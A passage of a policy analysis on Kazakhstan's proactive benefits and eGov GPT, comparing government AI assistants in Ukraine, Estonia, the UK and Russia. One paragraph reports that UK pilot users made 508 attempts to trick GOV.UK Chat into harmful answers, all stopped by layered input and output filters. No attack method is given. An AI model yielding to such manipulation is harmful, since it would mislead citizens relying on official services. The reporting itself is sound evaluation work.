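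Suppose the family applies, the software drafts a refusal based on the old wage, and an official signs it. The family's special rights are weaker because a human approved the decision, but the family has a refusal it can challenge.

The local government body should explain the refusal, since it took the decision. Article 9 of the Digital Code requires state bodies to give reasons for decisions they take using digital technology, whether or not a human was involved. Article 21 of the constitution also requires them to let people see documents and decisions that affect their rights. The family needs to know which income figure the software used, for which month and from which database, not just that their income is too high.

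If the family counts as a user, it can also ask the system's owner, probably the Labour Ministry, for an explanation and for the data behind the result. Under the AI law, these rights depend partly on the user agreement, which the owner normally writes. This is odd for a benefit, because a family in need can't apply elsewhere for better terms.

The law on personal data requires the agency or company that holds the wage record to correct the mistake within one working day, based on documents that prove the error. The local government body then has to reconsider the refusal. Neither can do the other's part, so the family may have to contact both. A well-designed system would reopen the case automatically when the record changed.

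The family would appeal through the ordinary channels, because neither the AI law nor the Digital Code creates a special body for such disputes. Article 104 of the Digital Code refers them to other laws. Under the administrative procedure code, in force since July 2021, people normally complain to a higher authority first and can then go to an administrative court. If the processing counts as automated under the law, the family can also file an objection with the data's owner or operator and appeal if the answer is unsatisfactory.

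Compensation for past losses is less certain. The constitution entitles everyone to compensation from the state for harm caused by the unlawful acts of state bodies or officials, and the AI law refers claims for damage to the Civil Code. But officials must take facts from the national registers, so an official who relied on a wrong entry may have acted lawfully. The family would then have a better claim against whoever failed to keep the record up to date.

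Online objections can work on a large scale when people have a decision to object to. In August, the Prime Minister's office reported more than 2.5 million enforcement inscriptions, which are notaries' orders to collect a debt without a court hearing, and about 700,000 objections, or about 28 for every 100 orders. The procedure now runs mainly through eGov Mobile. The rate would probably be lower for benefits, because debtors have a strong reason to object. A family that the card overlooked also has no decision to object to.

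A short notice would help families who narrowly miss the limit. It could list the recorded income, the number of family members and the limit, with a request to correct any mistake. Such notices would cost little, but they would have to make clear that they do not promise a payment.

### The case for help without an application

The government makes a good case for proactive benefits. According to the April review, people used to associate benefits with queues and certificates, but the state can now see a family's needs before the family asks. Prime Minister Bektenov told the August session that the state must continue to base its dealings with citizens on proactive decisions. The Digital Code includes the greatest possible shift to proactive services among the aims of digital transformation.

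People who most need a benefit often struggle to apply for it. A woman caring for a sick parent may not have time to find the right office, and a man who has just lost his job may not know that his family now qualifies. A message they can answer with "Yes" removes most of that work. A family that the card misses is no worse off than before, as long as it can still apply and officials don't treat its absence from the list as evidence that it doesn't qualify.

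The evidence of benefit so far consists mostly of counts of services. The Labour Ministry's platform offers 49 services electronically and another 28 proactively. These counts show that the approach works technically in many services, but not how many families received support they would otherwise have missed, which is the main reason for having the card. The ministry could estimate this by comparing the share of eligible families who received a benefit before and after it became proactive.

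### Officials who approve drafts unread

The government needs software to find people it could help without an application, but that doesn't require the software to draft refusals too. The drafts save officials time, though perhaps partly because officials check less.

Suppose an official receives 60 drafts in an eight-hour day. Checking one properly takes 15 minutes, and approving one without checking takes a minute. The official can check 30 and has to approve the other 30 unread:

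(30 × 15) + (30 × 1) = 480 minutes

If three of the 60 drafts are wrong, one or two will get through on an average day, even if the official catches every error in the drafts he checks. He could catch more by concentrating on refusals and unusual families. If his office raised his quota to 100 drafts, thorough checking would be nearly impossible, whatever the law required.

The Digital Code requires the software to let a person see a document's contents before signing it electronically, and to create the signature only after the person explicitly confirms. The official can therefore read the draft before signing it, but the law cannot ensure that the official does so.

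There are no published figures on how often local officials in Kazakhstan change drafts, so the worry that they rarely do is untested. Experience in Poland suggests it is reasonable. From 2014, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than 1% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

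Officials may rarely change drafts because they check them carelessly or because the drafts are nearly always right. To tell which, the rate of changes has to be compared with the rate of errors. If independent reviewers found that 5% of drafts were wrong and officials had changed 0.5%, officials could have caught at most a tenth of the errors.

The ministry could test this by adding invented cases with known mistakes to officials' queues and removing them before any payment or refusal went out. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If officials approved 60 of 100 faulty drafts, the ministry would know that their signatures were a weak safeguard. It should treat the result first as a sign of excessive workload or poor design, because officials who expected punishment would have a reason to look for the planted cases instead of reading every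 draft with the same care.

This test would miss families who never reach an official. To cover them, staff could contact a random sample of, say, 400 families just above the income limit each month and check their circumstances. If 12 of the 400 turned out to qualify, the error rate would be 3%, with a margin of about 1.7 percentage points. Among 100,000 such families, roughly 1,300 to 4,700 would then be missing a benefit.

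## Government AI assistants in other countries

In May 2026 Azamat Baimen of NITEC told Euronews that AlemGPT makes Kazakhstan a "global frontrunner". The claim holds for the number of services, as eGov GPT offered 55 in late November, more than any of the foreign assistants in the table below. But Ukraine launched a comparable assistant about seven months before Kazakhstan did, and far more people have used it. The British government has also published much better evidence of how often its assistant is right.

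Baimen gave a different reason in the sponsored article by Marabai, the "scale of its sovereign digital infrastructure". This is a weak argument because Ukraine launched its assistant on Google's cloud while it was still planning state computers for AI. Officials quoted in the article acknowledged that Singapore and Estonia already had a single AI window for public services. Both are weak rivals, since Estonia's assistant only answers questions and a Singaporean chatbot for official information was still in beta in August, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). Marabai's article does not mention Ukraine, the closest competitor.

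| Assistant | What it does | Services it completes | Language model | Published results | Main problem so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eGov GPT, Kazakhstan | Answers and completes | 55 on offer | AlemLLM and others | Uses and services delivered | Few new services since August |
| Diia.AI, Ukraine | Answers and completes | At least 4 | Google's Gemini | Users, messages, certificates | Short list of services |
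| Bürokratt, Estonia | Answers, hands over to staff | None | Moving to large language models | Number of institutions using it | High cost, slow uptake |
| GOV.UK Chat, United Kingdom | Answers | None | Anthropic's Claude | Accuracy, answer rate, satisfaction | Slow answers, errors on tax |
| Gosuslugi, Russia | Answers | 50 planned for 2026 | Not announced | None known | Still a plan |

### Assistants that complete services

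Diia, Ukraine's state portal, began issuing income certificates through a chat with its AI assistant in September 2025. The certificate arrives in the user's account and by email. In May 2026 the government added the assistant to its mobile app with three more services: residence certificates for adults, residence certificates for children, and traffic fines (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, *Diia.AI on mobile*, 2026).

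These services are easier to automate than some of Kazakhstan's. A certificate only repeats information already in state records, so no official has to make a decision. For a fine, the assistant sends a notice and a payment link. Kazakhstan's services include registering an address, which changes the record, and enrolling a child in school, which can take a place from another family. If eGov GPT completes such requests, Kazakhstan's lead is larger than the count suggests, although the rest of its 55 services may be mostly certificates too.

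Early figures show that few users of Ukraine's government AI assistant get a document from it. Digital State UA's *World's first national AI assistant* reported more than 35,000 users and over 1,000 documents soon after the launch. By March 2026, the assistant had more than 200,000 users and had issued over 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*. Both reports give a rate of about three documents per 100 users. One reason is that the assistant could answer questions about more than 200 services but complete only one.

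eGov GPT's totals from August work out at about 13 services per 100 uses, and the rate per person must be at least as high. Those totals are rough, but a gap this large suggests that a longer list of services leads to more completed requests.

Ukraine is still far ahead in the number of people reached. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that 3 million people used the mobile assistant for documents and fines in its first month. That figure may include people who only received a notice of a fine in the chat. But if just 3% of them completed a service, the same share as on the portal, the assistant would have delivered 90,000 services in a month, more than four times the 20,000 that eGov GPT had delivered by late August.

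Neither government has published an accuracy score for its assistant. Ukraine's ministry describes the mobile version as an open beta that is still learning and asks people to test it. InternetUA's *Голосовий помічник у Дія.AI* (2026) ("The Voice Assistant in Diia.AI") reports that the portal version has accepted spoken requests since July and that users can rate each answer with a like or a dislike. These ratings miss errors that users do not notice.

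Russia could reach more people than either country. Its digital ministry aims to offer the 50 most popular services on the state portal, Gosuslugi, through dialogue in 2026, according to Самусенко (2026) in *На "Госуслугах" появятся ИИ-помощники и агенты* ("AI Assistants and Agents Will Appear on Gosuslugi"). The ministry also wants the portal's chatbot, Robot Max, to cover more than 500 new topics and appear on 1,200 federal and regional agency websites. Gosuslugi has about 96 million monthly users, nearly five times Kazakhstan's population.

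On 27 November, the Russian minister Maksut Shadayev was still describing a national AI agent as a future possibility. He said Gosuslugi could become one because it already knows a lot about its users, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев допустил преобразование «Госуслуг» в национального ИИ-агента* (2026) ("Shadayev Says Gosuslugi Could Become a National AI Agent"). Kazakhstan had 50 services in chat by August, so it reached that number before Russia, unless Russia did so earlier without announcing it.

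Abu Dhabi may be a stronger rival than Russia. Its government app, TAMM, has more than 1,000 services, and in October 2025 the emirate announced a feature that renews licences and pays recurring bills for users who have set it up. If this works as announced, TAMM is more automated than Diia.AI and eGov GPT for these tasks, because people do not have to ask each time.

### National and foreign models

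Baimen's case is stronger on independence. Diia.AI launched on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and still uses Gemini. The ministry says that personal data stays within Diia's secure perimeter and does not enter the public version of the model. But razomua.media's *Every second adult Ukrainian in the app* reports that requests go to Google's cloud in anonymised form, and considers the data-protection questions unresolved. Both accounts can be true if Diia removes names and numbers before sending the text, though the remaining text may still identify someone.

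Ukraine is building a national language model and a state computing centre, both of which Kazakhstan already has. The Ukrainian model, Siaivo, had reached a version with 26 billion parameters by the autumn, about a tenth of AlemLLM's size. In March, the ministry expected the computing centre, built with NVIDIA, to open later in the year. The British team also tested open-source models but chose a commercial one because it gave the most accurate answers at an acceptable speed, according to its lead product manager. eGov GPT therefore depends less on foreign companies for its daily operation than the Ukrainian and British assistants do, but both countries were able to launch their assistants without a national model.

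### Six years of Bürokratt

In February 2020, long before the other countries in this section, Estonia's government published a plan for Bürokratt, a network of AI assistants through which people could use any public service, by voice if they wished. Six years later, Bürokratt still mainly helps people find information and transfers them to a customer service representative when it cannot answer, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page the Information System Authority updated in June 2026.

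The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025) found that the state had spent more than €6 million developing Bürokratt and that ten public bodies were using it, which is about €600,000 for each body. The OECD's *Burokratt* (2025) reports that it was in use in 22 "service environments" by March 2026, although one institution may have more than one.

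Bürokratt is cheap to run. Apolitical's case study *Bürokratt*, written with AI assistance, puts hosting at about €150 a month per institution, plus charges for language models. At that price, hosting for 22 institutions would cost about €40,000 a year. Getting institutions to take part and prepare their information was a greater difficulty than cost. Staff had to write and update a fixed set of questions and answers for the earlier chatbots, and the auditors noted that the quality of Bürokratt's answers depended largely on how much work each institution put into training it. Estonia is now moving to language models that search an institution's own texts, which should remove much of this work.

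Kazakhstan has required ministries to connect their agents for citizens to eGov GPT, which should be faster than Estonia's voluntary approach. But outdated guidance would still need to be corrected, and a ministry that connects reluctantly may do only the minimum.

The Estonian auditors also found that the government's list of more than 130 AI solutions was two to three years out of date, and experts doubted whether many of them were AI. The auditors surveyed 58 organisations, and the 48 that replied had fewer than 30 solutions in active use between them. Of the 20 organisations that had developed AI, 95% named a lighter staff workload as a benefit, but only 45% named lower costs. These were opinions rather than measurements, and the auditors concluded that most of the solutions were still being tested and did not yet bring significant savings or better services.

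### What the British tests found

The United Kingdom's Government Digital Service has been testing its assistant, GOV.UK Chat, since 2023. The assistant draws on about 80,000 pages of official guidance but can't see personal records, submit applications or give advice.

The team judges the assistant by six criteria, set out in Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026):

- **Groundedness:** the answer keeps to the official text that the software found.
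- **Relevance and answer rate:** it addresses the question, and the assistant handles questions outside its scope correctly.
- **Factual accuracy:** the official guidance supports every fact.
- **Factual completeness:** no necessary detail is missing.
- **Reliability:** the assistant performs consistently.
- **Reputational safety:** it avoids inappropriate or inaccurate text that would embarrass the government.

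Each change to the assistant had to improve at least one of these without making the others worse, so developers could not raise accuracy simply by making the assistant refuse more questions.

In the first of the two public pilots, 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions on the web. In the second, the team gave a test version of the GOV.UK app to 641 people, who asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. The team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the assistant's scope. If the published accuracy of 90% comes from these answers, its margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points.

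The satisfaction figures are much less certain. The Government Digital Service reported that 73% of app users in a follow-up survey found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. It analysed only 45 survey responses in the app study, and the percentages match 33 and 29 out of 45. If the percentages are based on those responses, the margin of error on the first figure is about 13 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 60% to 86%.

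User ratings of usefulness are also a poor measure of accuracy. Nearly 70% of users found the 2023 prototype useful, even though its answers were less accurate than the government required. Accuracy has risen since then, but the share of users who find the assistant useful has hardly changed. If Kazakhstan's ministry reports that most people like eGov GPT, that will be weak evidence that its answers are correct.

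The pilots also tested security. Users made 508 attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat into giving harmful or inappropriate responses, about one for every 50 questions, and its safeguards stopped them all. One set of checks blocks unsuitable questions before they reach the model, and another screens each answer before the user sees it. The true success rate of such attacks is therefore probably below 0.6%, though attackers who study the system may succeed more often. A successful attack would do limited harm because GOV.UK Chat has no access to anyone's file. eGov GPT works with citizens' records, so it needs stronger protection than a filter on the model's answers.

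These checks add to the wait for an answer, which averaged 10.7 seconds. Satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster answers. The British team would have to redesign its safeguards before it could display answers as the model writes them, as chatbots often do. Kazakhstan's developers probably face an even harder choice between speed and checking, because an agent that completes a service needs several steps.

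### Errors that people do not notice

GOV.UK Chat had a low-profile release to app users on 26 March 2026. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The app had 563,000 registered users that month (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026), so about 1.4% of them had tried the chatbot without any publicity.

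LITRG, a British group that helps people on low incomes with tax, soon tested the GOV.UK chatbot. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes common tax questions its staff asked in May. Some answers were good. When asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return, the assistant gave the correct threshold of £10,000 and warned that other circumstances might still require a return.

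The assistant also answered incorrectly when the staff asked whether someone who gave a house to a sister would owe capital gains tax. It said no, but British law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. If a woman bought a second home for £150,000 and gives it to her sister when it is worth £250,000, she may owe tax on the £100,000 gain even though she received no money.

A third answer was partly right. Someone with a £33,000 pension asked whether they had to repay their winter heating payment. The assistant replied "No", and only later in its answer suggested checking whether their income was over the limit. The limit is £35,000 of total taxable income, so a person with that pension who also earned £3,000 from a part-time job would have to repay.

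LITRG found accuracy below the official 90%, but it gave no score and stressed that its sample was small. Both findings could be right, because tax is harder than most subjects. Kazakhstan's own tax agent also scored far below eGov AI.

eGov GPT could have an advantage on the pension question. If it had access to income records, it could look up the part-time wage instead of giving an answer that depends on it. It would still make the same mistake if the wage record were missing, so it should show which income it used.

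Some users in the British team's first experiment underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK brand, according to Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). The same is likely in Kazakhstan, where most people already use eGov for documents that are almost always correct. Too much trust matters more there, because a user who trusts eGov GPT may also approve an application without reading it.

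The British team responded by adding links to the original guidance and a short introduction that tells people to check the answers. Users in the later pilots appreciated the links. The team also had the assistant ask a clarifying question when a request was ambiguous, because it could not confidently answer some questions as people had phrased them. eGov GPT could also ask clarifying questions, and could show a link to the rule beside each choice it makes for the applicant.

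### What the UN ranking measures

Kazakhstan's rise from 24th to 16th in the UN E-Government Survey is a real achievement, but it is almost no evidence about eGov GPT. The survey gives each country a score between 0 and 1, which in recent editions has been the average of three others:

score = (online services + telecommunications infrastructure + human capital) ÷ 3

The infrastructure part includes internet use and mobile subscriptions, while human capital includes literacy and years of schooling. These two parts make up two thirds of the score, and no assistant can change them quickly. For online services, assessors check the national portal and other government websites against a long list of questions, most of them about whether a feature exists. If an assistant raised a country's online services score by 0.03, the total would rise by 0.01.

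The timing makes it even less likely that eGov GPT contributed. Assessors for the 2024 edition examined websites in the summer of 2023, more than a year before publication. Ahn reports that the 2026 edition appeared in November. If the UN followed a similar timetable, the assessors had finished before eGov GPT launched in April.

Other countries' ranks also show that the survey does not measure what a government's AI assistant can do. In 2024 Estonia ranked 2nd and the United Kingdom 7th, but their assistants only answer questions. Ukraine ranked 30th, behind Kazakhstan, but was issuing certificates by chat in 2025.

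### Exporting eGov

Since December 2023 Kazakhstan has signed agreements to transfer eGov modules to Tajikistan, Sierra Leone and Togo, according to Ahn. The modules include Smart Bridge, a catalogue for connecting government systems, and Smart Data Ukimet, an analytics system. In September 2026 the ITU added specifications based on Smart Data Ukimet to a global collection that other governments can use.

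KazAID, Kazakhstan's development agency, supports the transfers with grants, so the recipients do not pay Kazakhstan for the modules. Their agreement to take the modules for free is weaker evidence of quality than a purchase would be. Usage figures for the three countries do not seem to be public.

Officials also have commercial hopes. Marabai reports that Kazakhstan's IT service exports reached nearly €1 billion in 2025 and could exceed €4 billion by 2029, with government technology as a leading driver. That would require growth of about 41% a year. Grants bring in no export revenue themselves, but they could lead to paid contracts for maintenance or further modules.

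Ahn suggests that eGov GPT could be the next export, but wants a public test in Kazakh and Russian first. He also cites Sangbu Kim, the World Bank's vice president for digital and AI, who said in June that Kazakhstan has a real opportunity to export digital services and AI. Kim was describing the country's general prospects, not assessing eGov GPT.

### What a receiving country would need

A copy of eGov GPT would be of little use without the systems it operates. The receiving country would need reliable registers of people and addresses, a way for agencies to exchange records, and digital identities that let citizens sign applications. Smart Bridge can help agencies exchange records, so it makes sense to send it before an assistant. Services must also be available online, because an assistant cannot submit a form to an office that accepts only paper.

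Estonia, one of the most digital states in the world, still struggles with data. Its National Audit Office found that as many as a third of the organisations it surveyed were not actively working to improve their data. At that rate, if a service needs records from three organisations picked at random, the chance that all three are doing this work is only about 30% (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔). Some of those that aren't may already have good data, but a country with newer registers should expect more trouble than Estonia has had.

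Each country would have a different language problem. AlemLLM's published scores cover Kazakh, Russian and English. They are of some use in Tajikistan, where many people speak Russian, and in Sierra Leone, where English is the official language. They don't cover Tajik, or Krio, which most Sierra Leoneans speak. Togo's official language is French, so AlemLLM would be an odd choice there. A recipient could replace AlemLLM with a model that performs better in its languages.

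The recipient would also have to decide where the model runs. AlemLLM needs a server with several expensive chips. Kazakhstan could host it in Astana, but then other countries' citizens would send their requests abroad, a risk Kazakhstan does not accept for its own officials' work. A smaller downloadable model on a local server would probably be a better start.

Grants tend to cover the start of such projects. The Estonian auditors found that AI development depended largely on outside funding, with EU grants supporting the major projects, while the state budget covered most of the maintenance costs. A country that received eGov GPT would need its own money and engineers to update the rules, correct errors and replace the model after the grant ended. Its laws would also have to specify who is responsible for a wrong application and how a citizen can challenge it.

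Estonia's Bürokratt is another free option, with open-source software that any government can adapt. It would do less than eGov GPT, but an assistant that only answers questions needs no access to personal records, so a country could introduce it while still building its registers. According to Apolitical, Estonia's chief data officer says that principles such as open interfaces and built-in identity and consent are easier to transfer than the technology, and he suggests starting with something as simple as notifications.

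Ukraine's experience suggests that a sensible next step is to issue one certificate from one reliable register. If the assistant makes a mistake, the citizen gets a wrong document and can ask for another. A government should let an assistant submit applications only once it can trace what the software did and on whose behalf. Estonia is working on this, and in June 2026 its prime minister backed a plan to give AI agents digital identities, so that software can act for a person or company within limits that others can verify and audit (Government of Estonia, *Prime Minister Michal*, 2026).
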